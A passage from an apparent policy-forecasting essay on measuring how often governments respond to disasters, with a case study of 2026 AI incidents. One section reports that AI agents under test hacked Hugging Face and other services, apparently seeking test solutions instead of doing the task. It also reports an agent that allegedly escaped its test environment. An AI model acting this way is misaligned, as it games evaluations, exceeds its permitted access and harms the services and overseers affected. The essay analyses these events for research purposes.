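The deadline has passed without a US limit on computing power for training, but this is weak evidence about whether the 30% was a good estimate. If no moderate catastrophe happened in time, the outcome tests only the 10% forecast. If one did happen, the 30% forecast still allowed a 70% chance of no restrictions. Someone who put the chance of restrictions after a catastrophe at 10% would have expected none with a probability of 90%, so the outcome favours that view by a factor of only 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. Even finding out which forecast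 to score would require searching the public statements of five governments and deciding which of the events they mentioned were disasters.

### How much attention depends on luck

A forecaster might avoid the circle by counting every event that received wide news coverage, but coverage depends partly on what else is happening. In May 1999 a storm in India killed a reported 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day a student shot and wounded six classmates near Atlanta. US television news covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims received no American aid. A similar storm about a year earlier, which killed 250, struck when there was less competing news. Television news covered it, and two days later the US ambassador declared it a disaster, which released American aid.

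Eisensee and Strömberg, in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), tested whether this pattern was general. They recorded whether the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance gave relief after each of 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002, which it did in 19% of cases. Worse disasters attract both more journalists and more aid, so simply comparing disasters with and without coverage would mislead. They therefore looked for things that reduce the space for disaster news but are unrelated to the severity of a foreign disaster.

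They used the Olympic Games and "news pressure", which is the number of minutes that evening broadcasts gave to their top three news segments, averaged over the 40 days after a disaster. They also allowed for differences between countries, years, months and types of disaster.

Heavy competing news and the Olympics each made a disaster less likely to receive coverage and relief. When the top three news segments took up 2.4 more minutes, the chance of coverage fell by about 4 percentage points and the chance of relief by about 3. The Olympics lowered the chance of coverage by about 5 points and of relief by about 6. To have the same chance of relief as a disaster on an ordinary day, a disaster during the Olympics needed three times as many deaths. A disaster on the days of highest news pressure needed almost six times as many deaths as one on the days of lowest pressure.

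Luck mattered most in borderline cases. Averaged over all disasters, news coverage probably raised the chance of relief by no more than 16 percentage points. For disasters that made the news only when little else was happening, the estimated increase was about 70 points, with a standard error of 25. Some disasters, such as the Indian Ocean earthquake of 2004, were certain to receive relief regardless of coverage. For AI, this suggests that timing would matter little after an enormous catastrophe but could decide the response to a warning shot.

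The type and location of a disaster also affected coverage. Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that, to have the same chance of coverage, a food shortage had to kill nearly 39,000 times as many people as a volcano, and a disaster in Africa about 45 times as many as one in Europe.

Relief went to 80% of disasters whose size, type, date and country made news coverage more than 90% likely, and to 10% of those for which the same factors made coverage less than 10% likely. A denominator limited to newsworthy disasters would therefore give a much higher response rate than one that included all disasters.

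The 19% depends on which disasters are counted in the denominator. The study left out 1,104 disasters in countries that had suffered only one disaster or had never received this relief. If none of those disasters received relief, the overall rate would fall to about 16%. Eisensee and Strömberg were studying the effect of news, and their estimates of it did not change when they added the countries that never received relief. But a forecaster who uses the 19% as a base rate would still be relying on a sample that excludes some disasters that received no relief.

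Foreign relief is also an easier response than a new law, because for most of the period an ambassador could release up to $25,000 without legislative approval. According to the study, media influence may be stronger in foreign policy than in domestic policy, where voters have more direct information. Competition for attention probably affects AI legislation too, but the study's numbers should not be applied to it.

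### What disaster databases include

The disasters in that study came from EM-DAT, an international database that held more than 26,700 records by August 2024. According to EM-DAT's *Entry Criteria*, an event needs to meet at least one of these conditions:

- at least ten people died or went missing;
- at least 100 people were injured, made homeless or otherwise affected;
- there was a call for international assistance or an emergency declaration.

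The last condition is an official reaction. Suppose two floods each kill four people and affect 60, but only one governor declares an emergency. Only the flood with the declaration enters the database. Anyone who then uses the database to calculate how often governments act after floods leaves out the other flood because its governor did not act. The remedy is to drop the records that meet only the last condition.

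For past events without figures, EM-DAT also accepts looser criteria, such as being the worst disaster in a region. This favours events that people thought worth describing at the time. The database covers technological accidents as well as natural hazards, but EM-DAT's *General Definitions and Concepts* limits the technological category to unintended accidents and excludes conflict. A deliberate cyberattack using AI would presumably be excluded, even if it killed people.

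Radix's *EM-DAT and quantitative analysis*, a commentary that welcomes the EM-DAT disaster database, notes that the database's managers do not claim to cover all disasters. Even among listed disasters, death tolls are often missing or unusable, and only 3,714 of the 5,212 records in Eisensee and Strömberg's sample had a usable one. Relief workers often collect such data, and the US aid agency is one of the main suppliers, so a disaster may have better figures because it received relief. A forecaster who drops records without a death toll may therefore exclude a larger share of the disasters that received no relief than of those that did, and overstate the response rate.

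AI has no equivalent of EM-DAT's casualty thresholds. The AI Incident Database, the best-known collection, accepts any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. Members of the public submit reports, mostly news articles, and editors review them. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database as of March 2025 and concluded that it is not a representative record of AI harms. Journalists prefer surprising or controversial stories, contributors submit only a small fraction of those, and nearly all the articles are in English.

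Richards and colleagues advise against using the number of articles per incident, which ranges from 1 to 58, as a measure of public attention. A single prolific contributor often supplies most of the articles on an incident, and one such contributor said they stopped searching when new articles added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time.

Self-driving cars allow a direct check on incident databases, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared those reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database recorded at most four self-driving incidents a month, and none in more than half of the months, while California recorded at least one collision every month and as many as 22.

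The two series hardly moved together. Their correlation was 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, and allowing for delays in reporting raised it only to 0.199. Abraham and colleagues also used each series to sort the months into phases, such as rapid expansion. The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was:

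(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 would mean complete agreement. Some mismatch is expected because California's reports include minor collisions that no newspaper would cover, and the database includes crashes elsewhere. But the comparison shows that a denominator drawn from press reports can miss most of the events a mandatory register would contain.

Counts from press reports also change over time for reasons other than danger. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards that also draws on the media. Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, report that the monitor's count rose from about 20 a month in 2018 to more than 500 by late 2023, with a peak of 844 in early 2024. They read this as a rapid escalation of risk.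 Abraham and colleagues argue that one cannot use such counts to tell a higher risk per use from wider use or more press interest.

Growth in the number of recorded events can lower the response rate, whatever causes the growth. Six government responses a year would be 2.5% of events at the 2018 level (240 a year) but 0.1% at 500 a month (6,000 a year). The rate would fall by a factor of 25 even though governments behaved the same way. A forecaster can reduce this problem by counting only events above a fixed level of harm, since a growing database probably gains more minor incidents than fatal ones.

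A rate per unit of use, such as incidents per million miles, helps to predict how many self-driving accidents will happen next year, whereas the number of responses per accident helps to predict what governments will do about each one. In California, the number of press-reported incidents stayed roughly flat from December 2020 to November 2024, while the number per million miles appeared to fall, though not by a statistically significant amount.

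### Counting the AI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and later reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July. The test measured skill at exploiting software flaws, and investigators believe the agents went looking for the solutions instead of solving the task. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently linked to such tests.

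*Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that OpenAI had disclosed by 30 July that the same incident also reached four other public services. In an account dated 26 August, OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but had told state investigators that more than 80 had occurred during testing.

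No court has tested these allegations, and the larger figure doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this figure exceeds the number outside researchers have found independently. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified.

These accounts give very different denominators:

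| Counting rule | Events |
|---|---|
| At least ten deaths or 100 people injured or homeless | 0 |
| The July intrusions, counted together | 1 |
| Each outside service reached in the July incident | 5 |
| Loss-of-control incidents that OpenAI had made public by 16 November, according to California | 27 |
| Loss-of-control incidents that OpenAI admitted to the state, according to California | More than 80 |

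The figure is zero because no casualties were reported. A forecaster who attributed one government action to these events would get a response rate of 100% when counting one event, 20% for five, about 4% for 27 and less than 1.25% for more than 80. Counting companies instead would give a denominator of at least three, because Anthropic and Meta have also said, according to NPR, that their systems hacked into places they should not have.

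The July intrusions are best counted as one event for this purpose, because they came from the same test and the same containment failure, and a government deciding how to respond would consider them together. Counting them as five would be reasonable when estimating how many organisations need better defences. The other incidents are harder to classify. On 20 September, for example, an agent in a training run allegedly escaped its test environment and reached an outside chatbot, which would be a loss of control but may not be a break-in.

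An incident's location can also be ambiguous. Some incidents in California's complaint involve Australian government websites, and TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports alleged access to foreign government databases that held health information. Classifying these incidents by where the developer is based would place them in the United States, while classifying them by where the harm fell would place the Australian ones in Australia, and researchers would then check whether the Australian government acted.

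Under the Metaculus workshop's definition, the lawsuit would not make the July attack a moderate catastrophe, because a state attorney general is not on the list of officials. A public statement of concern from a US cabinet member could, even if the harm were the same, provided the attack counted as a disaster.

The official reaction has also changed the number of known events. A state investigation made the figure of more than 80 public, so a company that no government investigates may appear to have had fewer incidents. This bias is the opposite of the one in recalled disasters, because an investigation adds previously unknown incidents to the denominator and so lowers the apparent response rate where a government responded. A fair comparison of companies or countries would require all of them to have the same duty to report, as California imposes for self-driving cars.

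A forecaster who uses these incidents should therefore state the date of the list. The known number of outside services in the July attack rose from one on 16 July to five on 30 July, although the attack had already ended. If the rule allows two years for a response, the July attack remains an incomplete case until July 2028. Counting only the recent incidents that have already drawn a response would push the rate towards 100%, so all recent incidents should be left out until their two years are over.

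## What counts as a government response

By December 2026, officials had reacted to the July attack on Hugging Face with letters, a Senate hearing, subpoenas, lawsuits and a voluntary agreement with AI companies, but Congress had not passed an AI safety law. Forecasters could reasonably score this as either a response or a failure to respond. The coding rule therefore has to state which actions count, how soon they must follow the event and who must take them.

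### From a statement to a fall in risk

Governments can react to a harmful event in at least eight ways, listed here roughly from the easiest to the hardest to achieve.

| Outcome | What a coder needs to find |
|---|---|
| Statement | An official comments on the event in public |
| Hearing or inquiry | A legislature or agency takes evidence or demands answers |
| Bill introduced | A legislator formally proposes a law |
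| Law enacted | The bill passes every stage, including signature |
| Rule issued | An agency publishes a binding requirement |
| Money spent | The government pays out funds and does not merely authorise them |
| Enforcement | Officials sue, fine or restrain someone under a law |
| Measured fall in risk | Harm becomes rarer or milder, on data collected the same way before and after |

Suppose that, out of 100 accidents, a minister comments on 80, parliament holds hearings on 40, members introduce bills after 25, and parliament passes a law after 10. Risk measurably falls after 3. The rate at which governments respond to accidents is then 80%, 3%, or something in between, depending on which outcome counts as a response.

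A forecaster who knows only how often officials make statements cannot reliably infer how often laws pass. This example has one law for every eight statements, but the ratio may be different for other events, as the contrast between school shootings and the *Exxon Valdez* showed.

The outcomes also don't have to happen in a fixed order. An agency can issue a rule under powers it already has, and a prosecutor can enforce an old law the day after an accident. Suppose regulators issued new rules after 12 of the 100 accidents, and five of those 12 also led to a law. Then 17 accidents (10 + 12 − 5) led to a law, a rule or both, so the 10% rate for laws understates how often governments imposed new requirements.

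The relevant outcome depends on the question. Carlsmith's fourth premise is false only if people prevent the damage, so a law that leaves dangerous systems in use does not count against it. The relevant rate for his argument is therefore close to the 3%, and a forecaster who used the 10% would overstate the chance of prevention more than threefold. The 17% is the relevant rate for a company that wants to know whether it will face new legal duties.

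### Goals, instruments and settings

Two laws can also differ greatly in how much they change policy. This is part of what political scientists call the "dependent variable problem", where the dependent variable is the outcome that researchers are trying to explain. Howlett and Cashore (2007), in *Re-Visiting the New Orthodoxy of Policy Dynamics*, argue that researchers disagree about the causes of policy change partly because they measure different things under that name. They quote a scholar of welfare cuts who thought the debate about causes could not get beyond hypotheses until researchers agreed on what counts as a cut. *Comparing apples and oranges* (2013) identified the same problem in research on how governments adapt to climate change.

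Howlett and Cashore start from the work of the political scientist Peter Hall, who studied economic policy in Britain and France and distinguished three orders of change. A first-order change adjusts a setting, for example by tightening a limit on car emissions. A second-order change replaces the instrument, as when a government drops the emissions limit and introduces an emissions tax. A third-order change alters the goal of the policy. Howlett and Cashore split each order into ends and means, which gives six components. Their examples come mainly from forestry and environmental policy:

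| | Abstract | Programme level | On the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends | Goals: environmental protection or economic development | Objectives: saving a species' habitat | Settings: the size of the protected zone along a stream |
| Means | Instrument logic: a preference for coercion or persuasion | Mechanisms: tax incentives or public enterprises | Calibrations: the level of a subsidy |

After an AI accident, a government might raise the fine for unauthorised access to computers, which changes a calibration. It might require a licence for training large models where it previously relied on voluntary tests, which changes the mechanism. Or it might accept slower progress in AI in exchange for safety, which changes a goal. If policy changed after 20 of 100 accidents, but only five of those changes went beyond settings and calibrations and one changed a goal, the response rate would be 20%,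 5% or 1%, depending on which changes count as a response.

The legal form of a government action is a poor guide to how much it changes policy. A statute may only raise a fine, while an agency rule may replace occasional inspections with compulsory licensing. A coder should therefore record both the stage the action reached and which component of the policy it changed.

Howlett and Cashore also cite research on farm policy in the European Union, Canada and Australia, where two decades of small adjustments to settings and instruments produced a fundamentally different policy. A coder who asked after each adjustment whether the goal had changed would have answered "no" every time. Howlett and Cashore recommend recording the direction of each change, to distinguish a series of steps in one direction from fluctuation around the status quo.

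Many policy scholars held that fundamental change usually requires an outside shock. Howlett and Cashore thought this view rested on "quite selective" studies of budgets and economic policy. In the US Pacific Northwest, for example, logging practices changed fundamentally because existing institutions required the protection of endangered species. A large change that follows a disaster may also have come from existing institutions, so its size does not show that the disaster caused it.

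### How long to wait

The *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in March 1989, and the Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990. A study that counted only laws passed within a year would have recorded no legislative response to the spill. Birkland's two-year window would include the act, but not the Pandemic Agreement, which governments adopted more than five years after COVID-19 appeared.

A longer window includes more late laws but also more unrelated ones. The figures below are invented and describe 100 accidents. Ten eventually lead to a law, and each year three more are followed by a law that would have passed anyway.

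| Window | Law prompted by the accident | Unrelated law only | Apparent response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 | 3 | 7% |
| 2 years | 8 | 6 | 14% |
| 5 years | 10 | 15 | 25% |
| 10 years | 10 | 30 | 40% |

The one-year figure is too low and the others are too high. With a ten-year window, three-quarters of the apparent responses are coincidences. Howlett and Cashore report wide agreement that studies of policy development must cover years or even decades. That is right for explaining how a policy developed, but a forecaster needs a window that matches how soon the danger could arrive. If AI systems could cause a catastrophe three years after a warning shot, a law that arrives in the sixth year is too late, even if the warning shot clearly caused it.

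The legislative calendar can also affect whether a bill passes. A bill in the US Congress lapses when that Congress ends, which happens every two years. A bill introduced three months after an accident may have 20 months to pass or only a few weeks, depending on when the accident happened.

### Responses that speed up the danger

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Americans feared that the rockets used to launch it could deliver nuclear warheads. Within a year the United States had created NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for teaching in science, mathematics and foreign languages. By 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled.

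On most of the eight outcomes, the response to Sputnik is one of the clearest on record. But the United States responded by developing the technology faster, so a forecaster estimating whether a warning shot will make governments restrain AI should not count it as a success. A ten-year window would complicate the score because it would include the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit. It is doubtful that Sputnik led to the treaty, since much else happened in the nine years between them.

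Suppose governments acted after six of ten events, tightening control after four and speeding up development after two. An overall response rate of 60% doesn't distinguish between these responses. Subtracting one count from the other would treat them as equal and opposite, but a crash programme may add more danger than a modest safety rule removes. It is better to report restraint (40%), acceleration (20%) and no action (40%) separately.

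If an AI accident led a government to conclude that a rival's systems were more dangerous than its own, it might spend more on defences, on its own systems or on both. A coder should judge the direction of a response by what the measure does, since almost any programme can be described as improving safety.

### States, firms and international bodies

After Three Mile Island, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which evaluates how well plants are run. The institute may have made reactors safer, but it would be wrong to include it in a forecast of whether governments act, because it was a response by firms. Including it would be reasonable if the forecast were about whether society corrects a danger.

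The number of governments under observation also matters. Suppose each of the 50 US states has a 3% chance of passing a law after an accident. If the states decided independently, the chance that at least one acts would be:

1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 78%

States copy each other and face the same lobbyists, so their decisions aren't independent, and the chance that at least one acts is probably lower than an estimate that assumes independence. Even so, "some state will act" is a much weaker claim than "this state will act". A law in one state may also leave most developers free to work as before, although a large state's law can affect firms elsewhere.

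Responses by international bodies need a separate coding rule because the strongest measures these bodies produce are often agreements that each country must then carry out. The two conventions that followed Chernobyl, for example, bind only the countries that join them. A coder has to decide whether adoption, entry into force or national legislation counts as the response, and should apply the same choice to every event.

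### Agreement between coders

A written rule still leaves room for judgement, so two people should score the same cases without seeing each other's answers. Suppose two coders decide whether a government responded to each of 100 accidents:

| | Coder B: response | Coder B: no response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: response | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Coder A: no response | 8 | 80 | 88 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

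They agree on 88 accidents, which sounds reassuring. But both usually answer "no response", so they would agree often even if they assigned their answers at random. Cohen's kappa allows for this. The chance that both say "response" at random is 0.12 × 0.16 = 0.019, and the chance that both say "no response" is 0.88 × 0.84 = 0.739. Expected agreement is the sum, about 0.758, so kappa is:

κ = (0.88 − 0.758) / (1 − 0.758) ≈ 0.50

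Coder A scored 12% of the accidents as having a government response, and coder B scored 16%. They agreed on only eight of the 20 accidents that either of them scored this way, so their disagreement is large compared with the response rate. They achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

The 12 disputed cases show where the rule is unclear. If coder B counted higher fines as a response and coder A did not, they can write down whether higher fines count and then score a new set of accidents. Rescoring the same accidents would partly test their memory of the discussion.

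Coders can agree closely, as measured by kappa, and still be wrong. Two coders who rely on the same history book will repeat its mistakes. If the book attributes a law to a famous disaster when the law was already likely to pass, both will count it as a response.

### How scoring errors move the rate

Two kinds of accuracy determine the effect of mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of real responses that the coder scores as responses. Specificity is the share of cases without a response that the coder scores correctly as having none. Together they give:

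observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

With a true rate of 10% and both accuracies at 90%, the observed rate is:

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%

A coder reviewing 200 accidents finds 18 of the 20 that had a government response, but wrongly records a response for 18 of the other 180. Half of the 36 recorded responses are therefore mistakes, even though the coder classifies 90% of the accidents correctly. When real responses are rare, the coder has many more chances to record a false response than to miss a real one.

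For the same reason, specificity matters more than sensitivity at low rates. The table keeps the true rate at 10%.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 18% |
| 99% | 90% | 18.9% |
| 90% | 99% | 9.9% |
| 60% | 99% | 6.9% |

When the true response rate is low, missing 40% of the real responses distorts the estimate less than wrongly crediting 10% of the other accidents with a response. Finding almost every real response makes the estimate slightly worse if false ones are still counted. When the true rate is high, the estimate is too low instead. A true rate of 90% would appear as 82% if 90% of the accidents that led to a response and 90% of those that didn't were classified correctly.

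A forecaster who knows the two accuracies can work backwards:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the example, this gives (0.18 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 10%. But small uncertainties in sensitivity or specificity can change the estimate substantially. If sensitivity is 90% and specificity is between 85% and 95%, an observed rate of 18% is compatible with a true rate from 4% to about 15%. Researchers can estimate sensitivity and specificity by thoroughly investigating a random sample of accidents in official records and comparing the results with the original scores.

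A low kappa is an indirect sign of this error. Two coders who were each 90% accurate on both measures, and whose mistakes were independent, would agree on 82% of cases. At a true rate of 10%, their kappa would be only 0.39. A study of rare responses can therefore have a low kappa and a measured response rate nearly double the true rate, even though each coder is quite accurate.

The formula assumes that errors are equally common for all events. But a coder may more readily connect a law with a famous disaster, because more people have claimed the connection. Suppose the true response rate is 10% and sensitivity is 90% for all disasters, but specificity is 80% for famous ones and 95% for obscure ones. The observed rates would be 27% and 13.5%, so famous disasters would seem twice as likely to change the law even though the true rates were equal. This error is separate from recall bias and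 can occur even in a complete register.

### Scoring the reactions to the July 2026 attack

The reactions to the Hugging Face attack make a useful test because many officials did something and few did anything binding. Three coding rules cover most of what a forecaster could mean by a response:

- Under the loose rule, an official body takes any public step on AI safety after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July.
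- Under the middle rule, it uses legal powers against a developer over loss-of-control incidents, or imposes a binding requirement because of them.
- Under the strict rule, a new law or regulation requires developers to reduce the risk of such incidents, and official records connect it with them.

| Action in 2026 | Loose | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House order on voluntary scrutiny of new models, June | No | No | No |
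| Senate inquiry and hearing, September | Yes | No | No |
| US–China dialogue, September | Yes | No | No |
| White House accord, 29 September | Yes | No | No |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, announced 1 October | Yes | No | No |
| Super Intelligence Force, 4 October | Yes | No | No |
| Lawsuit by eight state attorneys general, 14 October | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Federal Trade Commission subpoenas, October | Yes | Yes | No |
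| California's lawsuit, 16 November | Yes | Yes | No |
| Senators' letter to the White House, 18 November | Yes | No | No |
| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, 3 December | No | No | No |

Nine actions pass the loose rule, two or three pass the middle rule and none passes the strict rule.

The June order does not count as a response to the attack because it came first. It set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before their release, seemingly in reaction to cybersecurity risks, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A coder who looked only at the year would wrongly attribute President Trump's order to the attack.

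The accord is harder to score. Six companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is not a law and does not provide for a government-appointed auditor. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to aim for their board committees to review compliance by 31 January 2027. A forecaster who counts dated promises by firms could move the accord up to the middle rule, but should then check whether the firms kept them.

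Whether the accord tightens or loosens oversight depends on what it is compared with. It adds some oversight relative to no agreement, but Crowell & Moring thought the White House had apparently gone "in the other direction" from the June order, towards self-policing. The Super Intelligence Force is also hard to classify. It must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, but its stated purpose is to ensure that America continues to lead the world in the technology. It would probably not count as a response under a loose rule that required restraint.

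Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions, according to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026). His subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, at which Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the accord as unenforceable. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps. The next day, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking by those agents. The bill had not passed by 9 November, when the law firm Dickinson Wright discussed it in *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

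The dialogue with China is a response by two states, though so far it is mainly an agreement to talk. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists its aims, which include a direct channel for each side to alert the other to serious incidents, and this aim fits the July attack. Trump and President Xi Jinping later reached an understanding that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, which fits the attack less well. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the understanding isn't in any written statement from the talks, so a coder who requires a document would leave it out.

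The Federal Trade Commission enforces US consumer protection law, and its subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic pass the middle rule because a subpoena is a legal demand. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes requests for documents on security incidents and safeguards. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* dates the start of the investigation to the summer. If the investigation began before 16 July, the subpoenas could still count as a response to the attack, but the decision to investigate could not. The lawsuit by eight states, which alleges breaches of consumer protection law, passes the middle rule only if the complaint concerns loss of control over AI agents.

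One action can respond to several events. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) reports that, in their letter of 18 November, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds cited disruption to banks, data breaches at Japanese companies and flaws that AI had discovered in the PHP programming language. A coder should not count the letter as a full response to each of these events.

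The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act is in the table because a careless rule would count it, even though it doesn't deal with AI agents escaping from tests. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the bill, introduced in September, which changes federal permitting and protects electricity customers from costs linked to data centres. Trump signed it on 3 December. A coder who asked only whether a federal law affecting the AI industry followed within two years would record a success after less than five months. The same coder would also find a new regulation that has nothing to do with escapes. On 16 November the Commerce Department closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

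The nine actions that pass the loose rule count as only one case in a response rate. The July attack has had a response under the loose and middle rules but not, so far, under the strict rule.

A new law could still change the strict score. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Lau and colleagues relay a report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to expand the reporting of safety incidents. If the bill passed in 2027, it would follow the July attack, but also several later incidents and an election in which 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The order of events would not show which of these led to the law, although committee records might.

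## Response rates compared with change that would have come anyway

A disaster's effect on policy is the response rate minus the background rate, so two disasters with the same response rate can have very different effects. The figures below are invented and describe four policy fields over two-year periods.

| Field | Law after an accident | Law without an accident | Effect | Share of the laws after accidents that the accidents explain |
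|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | +50 points | 83% |
| B | 60% | 50% | +10 points | 17% |
| C | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0% |
| D | 60% | 70% | −10 points | None |

The last column is the effect divided by the response rate. In field B, 10 of every 60 laws that follow an accident exist because of it, and the other 50 would have passed anyway. This assumes that accidents never block a law that would otherwise have passed. In field D, accidents do block such laws, which could happen if relief work takes up the legislature's time.

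State gun laws in the United States show how close a real case can come to field C. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, counted 3,199 firearm laws in the 50 states between 1990 and 2014, or about 2.56 per state each year. If laws arrived at random at that rate in every state, the chance that a given state passed at least one in a given year would be:

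1 − e^(−2.56) ≈ 92%

A forecaster who checked whether a new gun law followed each mass shooting within a year would then find a response rate of about 92% even if shootings had no effect. The real chance rate is probably lower, because some states pass far more gun laws than others. Counting only bans on a particular weapon reduces the problem. Few states pass such a ban in any given year, so one that soon follows a shooting is better evidence of an effect.

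Subtraction also requires a fair comparison. If 60% of countries with a chemical accident pass a safety law and 40% of countries without one do, the difference is 20 points. But countries with accidents probably have more chemical plants and more inspectors, and might have passed more laws in any case. The difference has two parts:

observed difference = effect of the accidents + difference that would have existed anyway

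Suppose 60% of countries with accidents passed a law, compared with 40% of countries without them. If 55% of the countries with accidents would have passed one anyway, the accidents account for 5 points of the gap, and other differences between the two groups account for the remaining 15. Researchers can't observe the 55%, so they estimate it from similar places without accidents, from the same place at other times, or from decisions on unrelated subjects. Each method has different sources of error.

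### Whether a law passes, when it passes and what it says

An accident may bring forward a law that would have passed later. For example, a bill might have a 10% chance of passing each year, which an accident raises to 40% for one year only.

| Years after the accident | Law passed, with accident | Law passed, without accident | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| 2 | 46% | 19% | 27 points |
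| 5 | 61% | 41% | 20 points |
| 10 | 77% | 65% | 12 points |
| 20 | 92% | 88% | 4 points |

Twenty years after the accident, the country is about as likely to have the law as it would be if the accident had not happened, although the accident may have brought the law forward by a decade. The earlier date still matters if another accident would have happened during that decade.

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 is a strong candidate for a law that passed, or at least passed sooner, because of a disaster. *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?* (Kahn, 2007) quotes a 1989 *Congressional Quarterly* account that the House and Senate had been deadlocked since 1975 over a national law on oil-spill liability. Some frustrated supporters had predicted that only a catastrophic spill would end the stalemate. In March 1989 the *Exxon Valdez* spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil into Prince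 William Sound in Alaska. Both chambers then passed bills, the House by 375 votes to 5.

The length of the deadlock gives a rough estimate of the background rate. If the chance of passage in each year was *h*, the chance of going 14 years without a law was (1 − h)¹⁴. That is 49% if *h* was 5%, 23% if it was 10%, and 4% if it was 20%, so the background rate was probably well below 20% a year. At 10% a year, the chance of a law within two years would have been 19%, so the act would probably not have passed by August 1990 without the spill. However, the calculation assumes the same chance every year, and a stalemate may be close to its end without anyone knowing. It also doesn't measure how often spills lead to laws, and Congress stayed deadlocked through every smaller spill of those 14 years.

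The spill's effect on the content of the act is harder to judge. The act makes the owner or operator of a vessel or facility that discharges oil liable for cleanup costs and damages. The two chambers had disagreed about liability since 1975, so that idea did not come from the *Exxon Valdez*. But Kahn also refers to quotations from the time showing that the spill spurred members to vote for tougher rules. A historian could compare the bills from before March 1989 with the final text, because only provisions that first appeared after the spill could have come from it.

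The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 is weaker evidence that a disaster helped a law pass, but better evidence that it changed what the law contained. In the autumn of 1937, 71 adults and 34 children died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine for ailments from gonorrhoea to sore throats. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* describes the role of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in regulating new medicines as "born out of tragedy". Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, write that scholars of regulation commonly say new statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. They note that these events range from sudden disasters, such as the gas leak at Bhopal in India, to slow epidemics and works of journalism. Many of these would not meet Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event.

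The campaign for a new drug law was years old by 1937. FDA's own history, *Part II: 1938, Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*, reports that officials found a receptive audience for changes after Franklin Roosevelt's election in 1932. Journalists and consumer groups helped push a reluctant Congress to sponsor a bill to replace the 1906 law. About five years then passed without a new act, which is much weaker evidence about the background rate than 14 years without one. Even if the chance of passage had been 20% a year, there would have been a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of five years without a law. The act might well have passed in the early 1940s if nobody had taken the elixir.

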